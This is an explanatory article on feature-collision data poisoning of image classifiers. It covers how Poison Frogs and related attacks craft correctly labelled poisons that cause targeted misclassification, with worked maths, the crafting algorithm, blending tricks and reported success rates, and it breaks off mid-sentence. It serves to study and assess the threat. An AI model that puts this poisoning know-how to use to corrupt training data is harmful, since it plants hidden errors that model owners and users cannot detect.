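# Feature-collision poisoning attacks and their relation to backdoors

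## What feature-collision poisoning is

Feature-collision poisoning is an attack on the training data of a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into classes. The attacker adds a small number of correctly labelled examples that look ordinary but whose internal representations in the network nearly match that of an input from another class. A model trained on them may then misclassify that one input while classifying everything else about as well as before. The best-known form of the attack comes from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). In one of the paper's experiments, the attacker adds pictures of frogs to the training data to make the model classify a particular photograph of an airplane as a frog.

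The attack matters because people who train models seldom make all their own data. Ordinary computer security uses firewalls and passwords to keep outsiders away, but dataset builders harvest material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). An attacker may only need to put a picture where a scraper will find it.

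### Features and the decision boundary

An image classifier typically passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) write the outputs of layer $i$, called its activations, as $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$. The last layer computes one weighted sum for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. Everything before the last layer is the feature extractor, $f$, which turns an image $x$ into a vector of activations $f(x)$. This vector has about two hundred entries in the small network that Shafahi's group attacked, and 2,048 in InceptionV3, a widely used public network. In the space of these vectors, called the feature space, images that the network treats as similar lie close together.

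For a class $c$ the last layer computes the score $s_c(x) = w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$, and the model outputs the class with the highest score. Between "frog" and "airplane" only the difference matters:

$$s_{\text{frog}}(x) - s_{\text{airplane}}(x) = w \cdot f(x) + b, \qquad w = w_{\text{frog}} - w_{\text{airplane}}, \quad b = b_{\text{frog}} - b_{\text{airplane}}.$$

The decision boundary is the flat surface in feature space where this difference is zero, with frogs on one side and airplanes on the other. Training the last layer sets the position of this surface.

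Suppose a picture $p$ of a frog and a photograph $t$ of an airplane have nearly the same feature vector, which is called a feature collision. For any last-layer weights, the score differences of the two images differ by at most $\|w\| \cdot \|f(p) - f(t)\|$. If $p$ is in the training data with the label "frog", training moves the boundary until $p$ lies on the frog side, and $t$ will probably end up there too. The inequality does not guarantee this, because the boundary can still pass between the two points, and the gap between them can widen if training also changes the feature extractor.

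In this example, the airplane photograph is the target image and "frog" is the desired class. The ordinary frog picture the attacker starts with is the base image, and the altered version added to the training set is the poison. Papers on backdoors often use "target" for the class the attacker wants, so the word can mean the airplane image in one paper and the class "frog" in another.

### Why a picture of a frog can have the features of an airplane

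That such collisions exist at all is not obvious. The first hint came from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that nevertheless cause a trained network to output the wrong class. The early methods searched for a small change that produced a chosen wrong label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, left the label out of the search and aimed at the activations themselves. Given a starting image $I_s$, a guide image $I_g$ and the activations $\phi_k$ of layer $k$, they solved

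$$\min_{I} \; \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta .$$

The goal is to find the image whose activations are closest to those of the guide, with no pixel differing from the starting image by more than $\delta$. The experiments mostly used $\delta = 10$ on the usual 0 to 255 scale. With a frog as the starting image and an airplane as the guide, a successful search yields an image that a person calls a frog and that the network represents as an airplane.

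The searches worked surprisingly well. Sabour and colleagues drew 100 random pairs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ran the optimisation on the layer just before the class scores of a network called Caffenet. The network assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95 cases and to the starting image's class in none. In a wider set of pairs, the altered image ended up, on average, at about 12 per cent of its original distance from the guide. In 71 per cent of the 100 pairs, the altered image and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours in that layer, so the altered images did not sit at the edge of the guide's class. A poison made this way would have features typical of an airplane and would be unusual only among the images that share its label.

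To test whether training causes the problem, Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on networks with random weights. At that layer, orthogonal random weights gave the same average of 12 per cent, and ordinary random weights gave 26 per cent. The researchers infer that the structure of deep networks may itself be a significant factor.

The method did not always work on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters. For some images from CIFAR-10, the experimenters had to loosen the bound on pixels until traces of the guide became visible. CIFAR-10 is a set of very small photographs in ten classes, and it supplied the airplanes and frogs in the Poison Frogs experiments. Finding an imperceptible collision between large photographs therefore does not prove that an equally imperceptible one exists between small ones.

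### Attacks at test time and attacks at training time

Sabour's group altered images and showed them to trained networks. This is an evasion attack, which changes the input but not the model. To get an airplane classified as a frog by evasion, the attacker has to alter the airplane photograph itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data instead and leaves the airplane photograph unchanged.

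The difference matters when the attacker cannot change the input. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. She cannot edit those emails, but she can send her own, which end up in the filter's training data. The project page for the same work, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, also notes that staff at a security gate can ask people to remove hats and sunglasses, and that an attacker may want to have an unsuspecting stranger flagged, who is unlikely to wear a disguise.

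Poisoning attacks differ in who controls the labels. If the attacker does, the attack is almost trivial. The attacker adds the airplane photograph to the training set with the label "frog", and a network that fits its training data closely will reproduce the error. This is called dirty-label poisoning, and it fails when a person or process independent of the attacker labels every example, since an honest annotator will label an airplane "airplane". This is common in malware detection, where the maker of a malicious file can get it into a detector's training set, but engineers or third-party antivirus products decide its label. A clean-label attack has to work with the labels an honest annotator would give. Feature collision is one way to do this, because the annotator judges the pixels, while the last layer of the network receives only the features.

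Poisoning attacks also differ in how much of the model's behaviour the attacker wants to change. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to make the model worse on everything. It can do real harm, but an owner who measures accuracy on held-out data will see the drop. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction only on chosen inputs, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden must avoid affecting others. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) therefore give their attacker two goals, to have the target misclassified and to damage the classifier's overall performance as little as possible. The usual accuracy check is then little help, because one misclassified airplane among thousands of test images barely changes the average.

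Backdoor attacks are just as hard to notice but affect more inputs. The attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch, so that it classifies any airplane carrying the patch as a frog. However, someone must put the patch on the input at test time. Targeted poisoning doesn't require changing the test input, but the attacker must know the target in advance. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers on poisoning, notes that an attack built for one test image should not be expected to work on others, even of the same class.

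A backdoor attack does not have to use wrong labels. Cinà and colleagues come close to implying that it does when they define backdoor poisons as examples that contain the trigger and bear a label of the attacker's choosing, but their survey also lists backdoors with clean labels, some of them built by feature collision. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, still classify most backdoor attacks as methods that change inputs and labels together. Goldblum and colleagues instead distinguish attacks that touch only the training data from attacks that also need access to test inputs. This distinction is also less firm than it looks, because Shafahi and colleagues write that their unmodified target gains a "backdoor" into the desired class.

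### How the clean-label attacks came about

In 2017, the known ways of planting a specific error in a deep network required the attacker to have extensive control over training. Gu and colleagues assumed that a customer either outsources all of the training to a malicious firm or downloads a ready-made model from a malicious supplier. Such an attacker can add examples with any labels and alter the training procedure. Their backdoored street-sign detector reliably recognised triggers such as a yellow sticky note on a stop sign, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images. A backdoor in a classifier of American signs partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, and the retrained classifier performed 25 per cent worse on average when the trigger was present.

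*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presents an attack without most of those privileges. The attacker never touches the training process and knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data, which in the experiments was about 600,000 face images. Around 50 poisons were enough for a pattern, such as a particular pair of reading glasses, to produce the desired identity more than 90 per cent of the time. In another variant, which comes close to targeted poisoning with a wrong label, the key was a single image instead of a pattern, and five poisons were enough. Both variants still needed wrong labels. Goldblum and colleagues explain that because the poisons in both papers are mislabelled, the trigger is the only thing in the image that accounts for the label, so the network learns to rely on it.

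Clean labels came from another direction in the same year. Koh and Liang (2017) were studying influence functions, which estimate how the parameters of a trained model would shift if training gave slightly more weight to one example. For an example $x$ and trained parameters $\theta'$ the estimate is

$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -H_{\theta'}^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta'}(x)),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and $H_{\theta'}$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The estimate explains which training images lie behind a given prediction, and it can also run the other way, as a guide for altering a training image so that the loss on a chosen test image rises. By the account of Shafahi and colleagues, this worked in 57 per cent of attempts on a task of telling dogs from fish, with changes of at most 2 in 255 to any pixel and with retraining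 of the final layer only. The restriction to the final layer is important. Influence functions behave well for simple models on top of fixed features, but Goldblum and colleagues note that they capture the effect of training data poorly in modern deep networks as a whole.

StingRay, the attack in the paper by Suciu and colleagues, came out in March 2018. It assembles a set of inconspicuous, correctly labelled poisons and applies to several kinds of classifier, not only neural networks. Poison Frogs followed in April and appeared at NeurIPS at the end of the year. It replaced the influence estimate with a direct search for an image close to the target in feature space and to the base image in pixel space. Octavian Suciu and Tudor Dumitraș co-wrote both papers, so the two should not count as independent discoveries.

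### Questions for an assessor

Whether feature-collision poisoning threatens a particular model depends above all on which layers the training updates. In transfer learning, in the narrow sense of training only a final layer on top of a frozen feature extractor, a collision that exists before training still exists afterwards. End-to-end training changes every layer, so the network can learn to tell the frog from the airplane. Documentation may not settle which of the two took place, because the term "fine-tuning" can refer to either. Cinà and colleagues use it for the case in which the feature extractor stays untouched, while Goldblum and colleagues also speak of fine-tuning an entire model end to end, so an assessor should ask for the list of frozen layers.

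Suciu and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and its parameters, and the training examples. They add leverage, meaning the features the attacker can modify. Shafahi's group assumes full knowledge of the network and none of the training data. Full knowledge of the network is often plausible because many developers build on the same few public feature extractors. If the extractor is private, the attacker has to craft poisons on a surrogate model, and the collision may not transfer. Early evidence on transfer is mixed. On average, 54 per cent of the images that Sabour and colleagues made on one network fooled another, but usually into a class other than that of the guide, the image whose features they were made to match. A feature-collision poison that landed in the wrong class in this way would fail.

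The number of examples an outsider can insert is easier to establish, though percentages can mislead. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10 per cent of the training set as a small amount of poison. In a set the size of Chen's, that would be 60,000 images, but the attack used only 50, or roughly 0.008 per cent. For a dataset scraped from the open web, an absolute count is more useful. It also helps to know whether contributors supply their own labels, because an attacker who can do so does not need collisions.

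Finally, the assessor has to ask whether an attacker can alter the deployed model's inputs. If anyone can submit an image they made, backdoors and plain evasion are both possible, and evasion requires no poisoning. If the inputs come from a fixed camera or a supervised desk, a digital patch is hard to apply, but a physical trigger such as Chen's glasses may still work. Targeted poisoning also remains possible for any input whose features the attacker can predict.

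## Moving one image onto a target in feature space

Poison Frogs works best in transfer learning, where the feature extractor $f$ stays frozen. An attacker who has the same extractor can finish the poison before the owner trains anything. Frozen extractors are still widely used. According to *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), most of the models that score images during the training of text-to-image generators rely on frozen or partly frozen image encoders. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, still includes feature collision among its test attacks, again with an attacker who knows the extractor.

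### What the search minimises

The attacker chooses a target image $t$, say an airplane, and a base image $b$, say a frog. Shafahi and colleagues define the poison $p$ as the solution of

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the squared distance between the candidate image and the target in feature space, which is zero when the collision is perfect. The second term is the squared distance between the candidate and the base image in pixel space, and it keeps the poison looking like a frog. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective weights pixel changes relative to the remaining feature distance. With $\beta = 0$, the airplane photograph itself would be a solution, and an honest annotator would label it "airplane". With a very large $\beta$, the search returns the unaltered frog.

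The formula uses pixel distance as a proxy for how similar two images look to a person, and the experimenters tuned $\beta$ until the poisons looked realistic. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) puts the weight on the feature term instead and calls it $\mu$, so a large $\mu$ in that paper has the effect of a small $\beta$ here.

An example with two pixels and one feature shows how the trade works. Let $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$, with the base image at $b = (1, 0)$ and the target at $t = (5, 0)$. Their features are 1 and 5, and they lie 4 apart in pixel space. The extractor is ten times as sensitive to the second pixel as to the first, so the cheapest way to raise the feature is to move along the direction $(1, 10)$. An image $x = b + s\,(1, 10)$ has the feature $1 + 101s$, and the objective becomes

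$$(4 - 101s)^2 + 101\,\beta s^2, \qquad \text{with its minimum at } s = \frac{4}{101 + \beta}.$$

The part of the feature gap that remains is $4\beta/(101 + \beta)$. Three values of $\beta$ give these poisons:

| $\beta$ | Poison | Feature (target: 5) | Distance from the base image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1.040, 0.396) | 4.996 | 0.40 |
| 10 | (1.036, 0.360) | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 101 | (1.020, 0.198) | 3.00 | 0.20 |

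At $\beta = 0.1$ the collision is almost perfect, although the poison has moved only a tenth of the distance between the two images in pixel space. It also looks nothing like the target, whose second pixel is 0. At $\beta = 101$ half the feature gap remains, because $101 = 1^2 + 10^2$ is the squared sensitivity of the extractor. For the collision to succeed, $\beta$ has to be small compared with this value. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10 brings the poison only 0.04 closer to the base image (the frog) but makes the feature gap about ninety times as large.

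A real extractor is nonlinear and produces many features at once, but it has the same kind of uneven sensitivity. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) measured this in InceptionV3 while altering training images for its own attack. The altered images moved by less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a training image and its class centre when both were measured in pixel space, but by about the full average distance when both were measured in feature space.

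Some feature vectors are harder to reach than others. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) looked for images whose features would damage a model's overall performance, and found it difficult to turn the desired features back into acceptable images. Poison Frogs probably has an easier task, because it aims at a feature vector that a real photograph already produces.

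### The two-step algorithm

For a deep network there is no formula for the best $x$, so the search proceeds in small steps from the base image. It uses forward-backward splitting, a general method for minimising the sum of two functions. Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk (2014) review the method in *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation*, and the first two of them also co-wrote the Poison Frogs paper. Each iteration handles one term of the objective at a time:

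$$\hat{x}_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda \nabla_x \|f(x_{i-1}) - f(t)\|^2, \qquad x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta\, b}{1 + \lambda\beta}.$$

The forward step is ordinary gradient descent. The attacker computes how each pixel affects the feature distance to the target and changes the pixels a little in the direction that reduces that distance, with $\lambda$ setting the step size. This step does not constrain how the image looks. The backward step, also called a proximal step, averages the result with the base image using fixed weights, which shrinks every pixel's difference from the base image by the same factor.

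In the two-pixel example with $\lambda = 0.004$, the first forward step moves the image from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.032, 0.32)$ and raises its feature from 1 to 4.23. With $\beta = 0.1$, the backward step barely changes the feature, and further iterations bring it to 4.996. With $\beta = 101$, the backward step lowers the feature to 2.79, and the iterations settle at 3, where each backward step exactly undoes the forward step before it.

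These numbers use the exact proximal step for the objective. That step has $2\lambda\beta$ where the published algorithm has $\lambda\beta$, so the published algorithm, as written, solves the problem with half the stated $\beta$. This doesn't affect whether the attack works, because the experimenters tune $\beta$ anyway, but it matters to anyone trying to reproduce a result from the formula alone.

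For convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, the method converges if the step size is below a known limit, which is about 0.0099 in the example. The feature distance in a deep network is not convex, and Goldstein and colleagues warn that the method may then stop short of the best solution or fail to converge. They add that the result depends on the starting point and recommend capping the number of iterations. A model owner who runs the attack on their own extractor and finds no good poison therefore can't rule out that a better search would find one.

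The paper's supplement replaces the penalty with a limit $\epsilon$ on the change to each pixel. The search then has the same form as the one Sabour and colleagues ran on trained networks. After each gradient step, the algorithm clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its value in the base image. Clipping is also a backward step, because it moves the image to the nearest image within the limit.

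The penalty and the limit favour different changes. With a per-pixel limit of $\epsilon = 0.2$ in the two-pixel example, the best image is $(1.2, 0.2)$, with a feature of 3.2. The penalty at $\beta = 101$ changed the second pixel by almost the same amount but left the first nearly unchanged, since changing it has little effect on the feature. The limit lets every pixel change by the full $\epsilon$, but the penalty allows a few larger changes if the rest of the image stays close to the base. When a paper describes its poisons as imperceptible, it is worth checking which constraint it used.

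### How one poison turns the boundary

The poison now goes into the training set with the label "frog". To see what happens to the last layer, imagine a feature space with only two dimensions, $u$ and $v$. The training set has a frog at $(0, 0)$ and airplanes at $(4, 2)$ and $(4, 3)$. The target is an airplane at $(4, 0)$ that is not in the training set. Suppose training finds the maximum-margin line, the separating line that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

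Without the poison, the closest pair from opposite classes is $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 2)$. The maximum-margin line is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them, $2u + v = 5$. The target has $2u + v = 8$, so it falls on the airplane side and the model classifies it correctly.

The attacker adds a poison at $(4, 0.1)$, almost on top of the target. The closest pair is now the poison and the airplane at $(4, 2)$, so the boundary turns by 63 degrees to $v = 1.05$, the line halfway between them. Every training example is still on its correct side, with the frog and the poison below the line and the two airplanes above it. The target, at $v = 0$, is now below the line too, so the model classifies it as a frog.

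The target changed sides because the poison was much closer to it than to the new boundary. Zhu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this: the target takes the poison's class if its feature distance to the poison is smaller than the poison's margin, which is the poison's distance from the boundary after training. In the example, the distance is 0.1 and the margin is 0.95.

A poison can be the target's nearest neighbour and still fail. Suppose the attacker had placed the poison at $(3, -1.6)$ instead. It would lie 1.89 from the target, closer than any other training example. The maximum-margin line would become $8u + 15v = 31$. The left side is 32 for the target, so the model would still classify the target as an airplane. The poison's margin would be 1.82, slightly less than its distance to the target. Zhu and colleagues illustrate a similar failure with two poisons.

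The maximum-margin line is a reasonable stand-in for a trained last layer. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the usual classification loss, without regularisation, turns the boundary towards the maximum-margin direction whenever a linear boundary can separate the classes. Convergence is very slow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that late training mostly makes the weights larger while their direction moves slowly towards the limit. The theorem also assumes a boundary through the origin, but the lines above do not pass through it, and the experiments below used Adam, a variant of gradient descent, for a limited time. The example therefore explains why the boundary turns, but its 63 degrees is not a prediction for a real network.

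### A perfect collision is a mislabelled target

The reason a clean label offers so little protection here is visible in the loss that the last layer minimises. Write $W$ and $c$ for the weights and constants of the last layer and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. The total is

$$\sum_{i} \ell\big(W f(x_i) + c,\; y_i\big) + \ell\big(W f(p) + c,\; \text{frog}\big).$$

This expression depends on the images only through their features. If $f(p) = f(t)$, the last term equals $\ell(W f(t) + c, \text{frog})$ for every $W$ and $c$. This is the loss term the owner would get by adding the airplane photograph itself to the training set with the label "frog". If training also starts from the same weights and uses the examples in the same order, the two training sets produce the same last layer.

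With a frozen extractor, a perfect collision makes a clean-label attack equivalent to the dirty-label attack that honest annotation should prevent. Inspecting the labels more closely cannot help, because the poison's label is correct. The equivalence assumes that the owner feeds the images to the extractor unaltered. Random crops or flips during training could give the poison and the target different features, even if the original images' features matched exactly.

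Zhu and colleagues show that if every linear classifier that puts a single poison in the desired class must also put the target there, the two feature vectors have to be identical. If the vectors are only close, the attack's success depends on the last layer that the owner trains.

Research on mislabelled data does not necessarily apply to feature collisions. For instance, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who flips labels in the existing training set to change the prediction on one test point. It assumes that the test point does not occur in that set under any label. A perfect collision adds a training point equivalent to the test point in feature space, so a classifier that withstands many flipped labels may still misclassify the test point after one collision.

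### One poison among dogs and fish

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on the task Koh and Liang had used, telling dogs from fish in ImageNet photographs. They froze every layer of InceptionV3 except the last and took 900 training images of each class. Removing test images that also appeared in the training set left 698 dogs and 401 fish. They used each of these 1,099 images as the target in a separate run. For each run, they made one poison from a base image of the other class, added it to the 1,800 clean images and trained the last layer from random weights for 100 epochs, or passes through the data.

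The search for each poison ran for at most 1,000 iterations and stopped earlier if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space, the smallest distance between any two training images. The experimenters scaled $\beta$ to the size of the base image, using $\beta = 0.25 \cdot 2048^2 / d_b^2$, where $d_b$ is the image's dimensionality. If $d_b$ counts every colour value, a square colour image 299 pixels wide gets a $\beta$ of about 0.000015. Values of $\beta$ from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. The attack worked with any base image, but the search needed fewer iterations when the base image had a higher resolution.

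All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The model gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6 per cent, so a rule that sends uncertain predictions to a person would have missed most of the errors. Test accuracy was 99.5 per cent before poisoning and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two of the 1,099 test images, and by 0.4 points at worst. The variant that limits pixel changes to 2 out of 255 also succeeded every time. The poisons shown in the paper look the same as their base images, but the experimenters judged this by eye and did not ask annotators to label them.

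To check the explanation, the researchers compared the last layer's weight vector with and without the poison. The poison had rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first epoch. From this they infer that the attack may work even if the owner's training settings are far from ideal.

Such a turn would reduce accuracy in the two-dimensional example, where the poisoned boundary misclassifies a new frog at $(0, 2)$ that the clean boundary classified correctly. It may reduce accuracy so little in InceptionV3 because the network has 2,048 feature dimensions, and ordinary dogs and fish may vary little in many of them. Koh and Liang observed that their attack moved training images in a direction of low variance, which made the model overfit in that direction. If collision poisons do the same, the boundary can turn a lot in directions that hardly matter for ordinary images.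 The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

### The comparison with influence functions

In the earlier influence-function attack, Koh and Liang changed the prediction on 335 of 591 targets (57 per cent) by altering one training image out of 1,800. They altered the image over 100 iterations, retraining the last layer after each one.

That figure and the 100 per cent for Poison Frogs were measured under different conditions. Koh and Liang altered an image that was already in the training set, while the Poison Frogs attack added one. They also attacked only the 591 of 600 test images that the clean model had classified correctly. The Poison Frogs experiment targeted all 1,099 images in its test set, which at 99.5 per cent accuracy would include about five that the clean model already got wrong.

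The limit on pixel changes differed much more. The Poison Frogs paper attributes a limit of 2 in 255 to the earlier work and adopts it for its own pixel-limited variant, but Koh and Liang describe a stricter rule, under which the altered image must keep the same 8-bit representation as the original. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so saving the altered image that way would erase the change. Koh and Liang's attack succeeded more than half the time with changes that exist only in higher-precision arithmetic. A collision poison with changes of up to 2 in 255 can survive being saved, posted and downloaded if no lossy compression is applied.

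The gap between 57 and 100 per cent therefore does not measure how much better feature collision is under equal limits. With two altered images, Koh and Liang changed the prediction on 77 per cent of their targets, and with ten they failed on only one of the 591. The clearer advantage of feature collision is that the attacker needs only the extractor, the target and a base image. The influence-function attack requires the training data and a trained last layer, and it repeats the training many times.

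### Why the last layer could fit every poison

Shafahi and colleagues caution that an attacker cannot generally expect 100 per cent success in transfer learning. The dog-and-fish model had 2,048 trainable weights for its boundary and only 1,801 training examples, including the poison. A layer with more weights than examples can fit almost any set of labels, so it can always put the poison on the side of the boundary that matches its label.

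A short calculation shows why. Put the feature vectors of the training images into the rows of a matrix $X$ and write their labels as a vector $y$ of plus and minus ones. If no row is a combination of the others, the matrix $XX^\top$ is invertible, and the weights

$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

satisfy $Xw = y$ exactly. Every example then gets its own label, whatever the labels are. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses the same construction to show that data are almost certain to be separable when there are far more dimensions than examples.

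The Poison Frogs paper states the condition more loosely, as the absence of duplicate images, which is not quite enough. If three different images have features on one straight line and the middle one has a different label from the other two, no linear boundary can classify all three correctly. This problem did not arise in the experiments, where the last layer classified every training image correctly and the training loss fell below 0.00001.

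If an owner has 100,000 training images and the same extractor, the calculation no longer guarantees that a linear boundary will fit the data. A single poison surrounded by correctly labelled fish may end up on the wrong side of the boundary, in which case the target is still classified as a fish. Koh and Liang likewise expected their attack to become harder as the training set grew. An assessor can compare the number of training examples with the number of features to find out whether one poison is certain to fit, but a large training set does not rule the attack out, because a linear boundary can often fit the data without that guarantee.

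A smaller experiment in the supplement goes slightly beyond the guaranteed case. The experimenters added 900 cats, for 2,700 clean images in three classes, and attacked 100 random targets. Every attack succeeded, and accuracy on clean test images was 96.4 per cent. Shafahi and colleagues explain the result by comparing the layer's $2{,}048 \times 3 = 6{,}144$ weights with the 2,700 examples, and suggest that extra classes may help the attacker. This comparison doesn't prove that a fit is guaranteed, because fixing the scores of three classes takes three equations for each example, or 8,100, which is more than the number of weights. Correct classification only requires the right class to score highest, which the layer achieved. The attack can thus succeed without a guaranteed fit, at least when the examples outnumber the features by about a third.

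Both experiments use one extractor, a few easily separated classes and an attacker who has the exact network. Goldblum and colleagues cite later tests in which feature collision was brittle when the attacker did not know the victim's architecture and training settings.

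## What changes when the whole network is retrained

When training updates every layer, it can undo a collision. Shafahi and colleagues found that one poison was no longer enough in this setting, so they used about 50, each containing a faint copy of the target. The attacks that later succeeded against networks trained from random weights targeted the training process instead of relying on collisions.

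### How retraining undoes a collision

The end-to-end tests used CIFAR-10 and a scaled-down version of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. The experimenters trained it on clean data, added the poison and then trained every layer for ten more epochs. In one illustrative run, with an airplane as the target and a frog as the base image, the features of the poison and the target overlapped before retraining. Afterwards, the poison's features were back among those of the frogs, and the target's were still among those of the airplanes. The last layer's boundary hardly moved, whereas it had turned by 23 degrees on average when the feature extractor was frozen.

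Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which respond to simple patterns in the pixels. The search for a poison exploits flaws in these layers to place an image of a frog among the airplanes in feature space. The poison is labeled "frog", so this placement counts as an error, and training corrects the flaws that caused it.

The two-pixel example from the previous section shows how this can happen. The extractor is $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$. Let clean frogs lie at $(1, 0)$ and clean airplanes, including the target, at $(5, 0)$, with the boundary at a feature value of 3. A poison at $(1, 0.4)$ has the feature 5, so it collides exactly with the target. No clean image uses the second pixel, so the clean data never constrained its weight of 10. Retraining can reduce this weight to 0. The poison's feature then falls to 1, on the frog side of the boundary, while the features of all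 clean images stay the same, so the boundary does not have to move.

### Blending the target into many base images

To keep the poison and the target together, the experimenters mixed a faint copy of the target into each base image before searching for the collision:

$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, t + (1 - \gamma)\, b .$$

This technique, which the paper calls watermarking, used an opacity $\gamma$ of 20 or 30 per cent. The poisons were also made from many different base images, so that the network would have to learn to separate all of them from the target at once.

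A small extension of the example shows why the parts depend on each other. Give the target a detail that no clean training image has: a third pixel with the value 0.4, on which the extractor's weight is initially 0. Blending at 30 per cent gives a poison 2.2 in the first pixel and 0.12 in the third. The collision search then adds 0.28 in a pixel with a weight of 10, which brings the poison's feature to 5. Poisons from different base images each use a different one of these oversensitive pixels. Suppose retraining makes the smallest change to the weights (by the sum of squares) that brings every poison's feature down to 2.5 or less without changing the features of the clean frogs and airplanes. With five poisons, the target ends up here:

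| Poisons | Target's feature | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Different bases, collision search, no blending | 5.00 | airplane |
| Different bases, blending, no collision search | 5.00 | airplane |
| One base, blending and collision search | 3.71 | airplane |
| Different bases, blending and collision search | 1.01 | frog |

Without blending, training corrects the oversensitive pixels, which the target doesn't have. Without the collision search, the poisons have a feature of 2.2 and already count as frogs, so training has nothing to correct. If all five poisons come from one base image, they share one oversensitive pixel, and training corrects them mostly by lowering its weight. If they come from different bases, the only thing they share that training can use to correct them is the target's own detail. The smallest change then puts a large negative weight on that detail, which moves the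 target across the boundary.

Shafahi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real network. With 50 poisons and one airplane target, the attack succeeded when they used all three parts and failed when they left out any one of them. To explain why it failed with only one base image, they compare it to adversarial training, in which a network becomes robust to alterations of an image by training on altered versions with the correct label. This ablation shows only one target, which the clean network gave about a 70 per cent probability of being an airplane, so it can't measure how much each part contributes in general.

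Attacks on a frozen extractor rotate the decision boundary. When the whole network was retrained, the successful attacks instead moved the target's features across the boundary into the cluster of frogs, and the boundary rotated by less than a degree. Comparing the last layer's weights before and after training would therefore not reveal the attack.

### How often it worked

The experimenters varied the number of poisons from 1 to 70 and ran 30 trials with random targets for each number. They counted an attack as successful only if the network predicted the desired class. The success rate rose steadily with the number of poisons and fell when they lowered the opacity. With 50 poisons, or 0.1 per cent of the 50,000 training images, attacks that used dog images to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded about 60 per cent of the time.

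An attacker who can choose among targets may succeed more often with outliers, which lie far from the other images of their class. The experimenters took the 50 airplane images that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence, and attacked each with 50 poisoned frog images. The attack succeeded on 70 per cent of them, compared with 53 per cent of randomly chosen airplanes. If the 53 per cent comes from the usual 30 trials, or 16 successes, chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of this size.

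The victim network was also weak. It classified all its training images correctly but only 74.5 per cent of the clean test images, whereas the deeper, more modern ResNet-18 networks in later experiments reached 92 to 95 per cent on the same dataset. Retraining began from pretrained weights that the attacker knew, so the collision existed from the start. A network trained from random weights starts with no useful features, and the attacker can't know which ones it will develop.

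### Whether a blended frog still passes as a frog

At 30 per cent opacity, every pixel moves 30 per cent of the way towards the target. A pixel changes by 60 brightness levels out of 255 where the frog and the airplane differ by 200. Later attacks usually limit the change to 8 or 16 levels. The term "clean-label" therefore fits these poisons less well than the nearly invisible ones in the dog-and-fish experiment.

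Shafahi and colleagues say the overlay is often hard to recognise at 30 per cent in the small CIFAR-10 images and noticeable at 50 per cent. Dogs blended with birds looked cleaner than frogs blended with airplanes, and they concede that the frogs do not always look clean. They argue that an annotator who didn't know the target or see the poisons side by side would probably not flag them, but they did not test this on annotators. By contrast, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, put watermarking in a separate category from clean-label attacks and say that automated checks of an example's neighbours in feature space detect it easily.

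However, human inspectors often miss subtler changes. According to *SAGE*, 48 professional annotators who inspected 16 attacks missed more than 86 per cent of the poisons that altered images but kept their labels. This figure covers a range of attacks and does not measure how visible a 30 per cent blend is. An annotator asked only to name the main object would probably still answer "frog", so a correct label does not show that anyone looked for a second image underneath.

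### Choosing poisons by simulating training

What the attacker really wants is a set of poisons that produces the wrong prediction after the owner has finished training. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, made this the objective. Let $X_p$ be the poisons, $X_c$ the clean images and $Y$ the correct labels of both. The problem is

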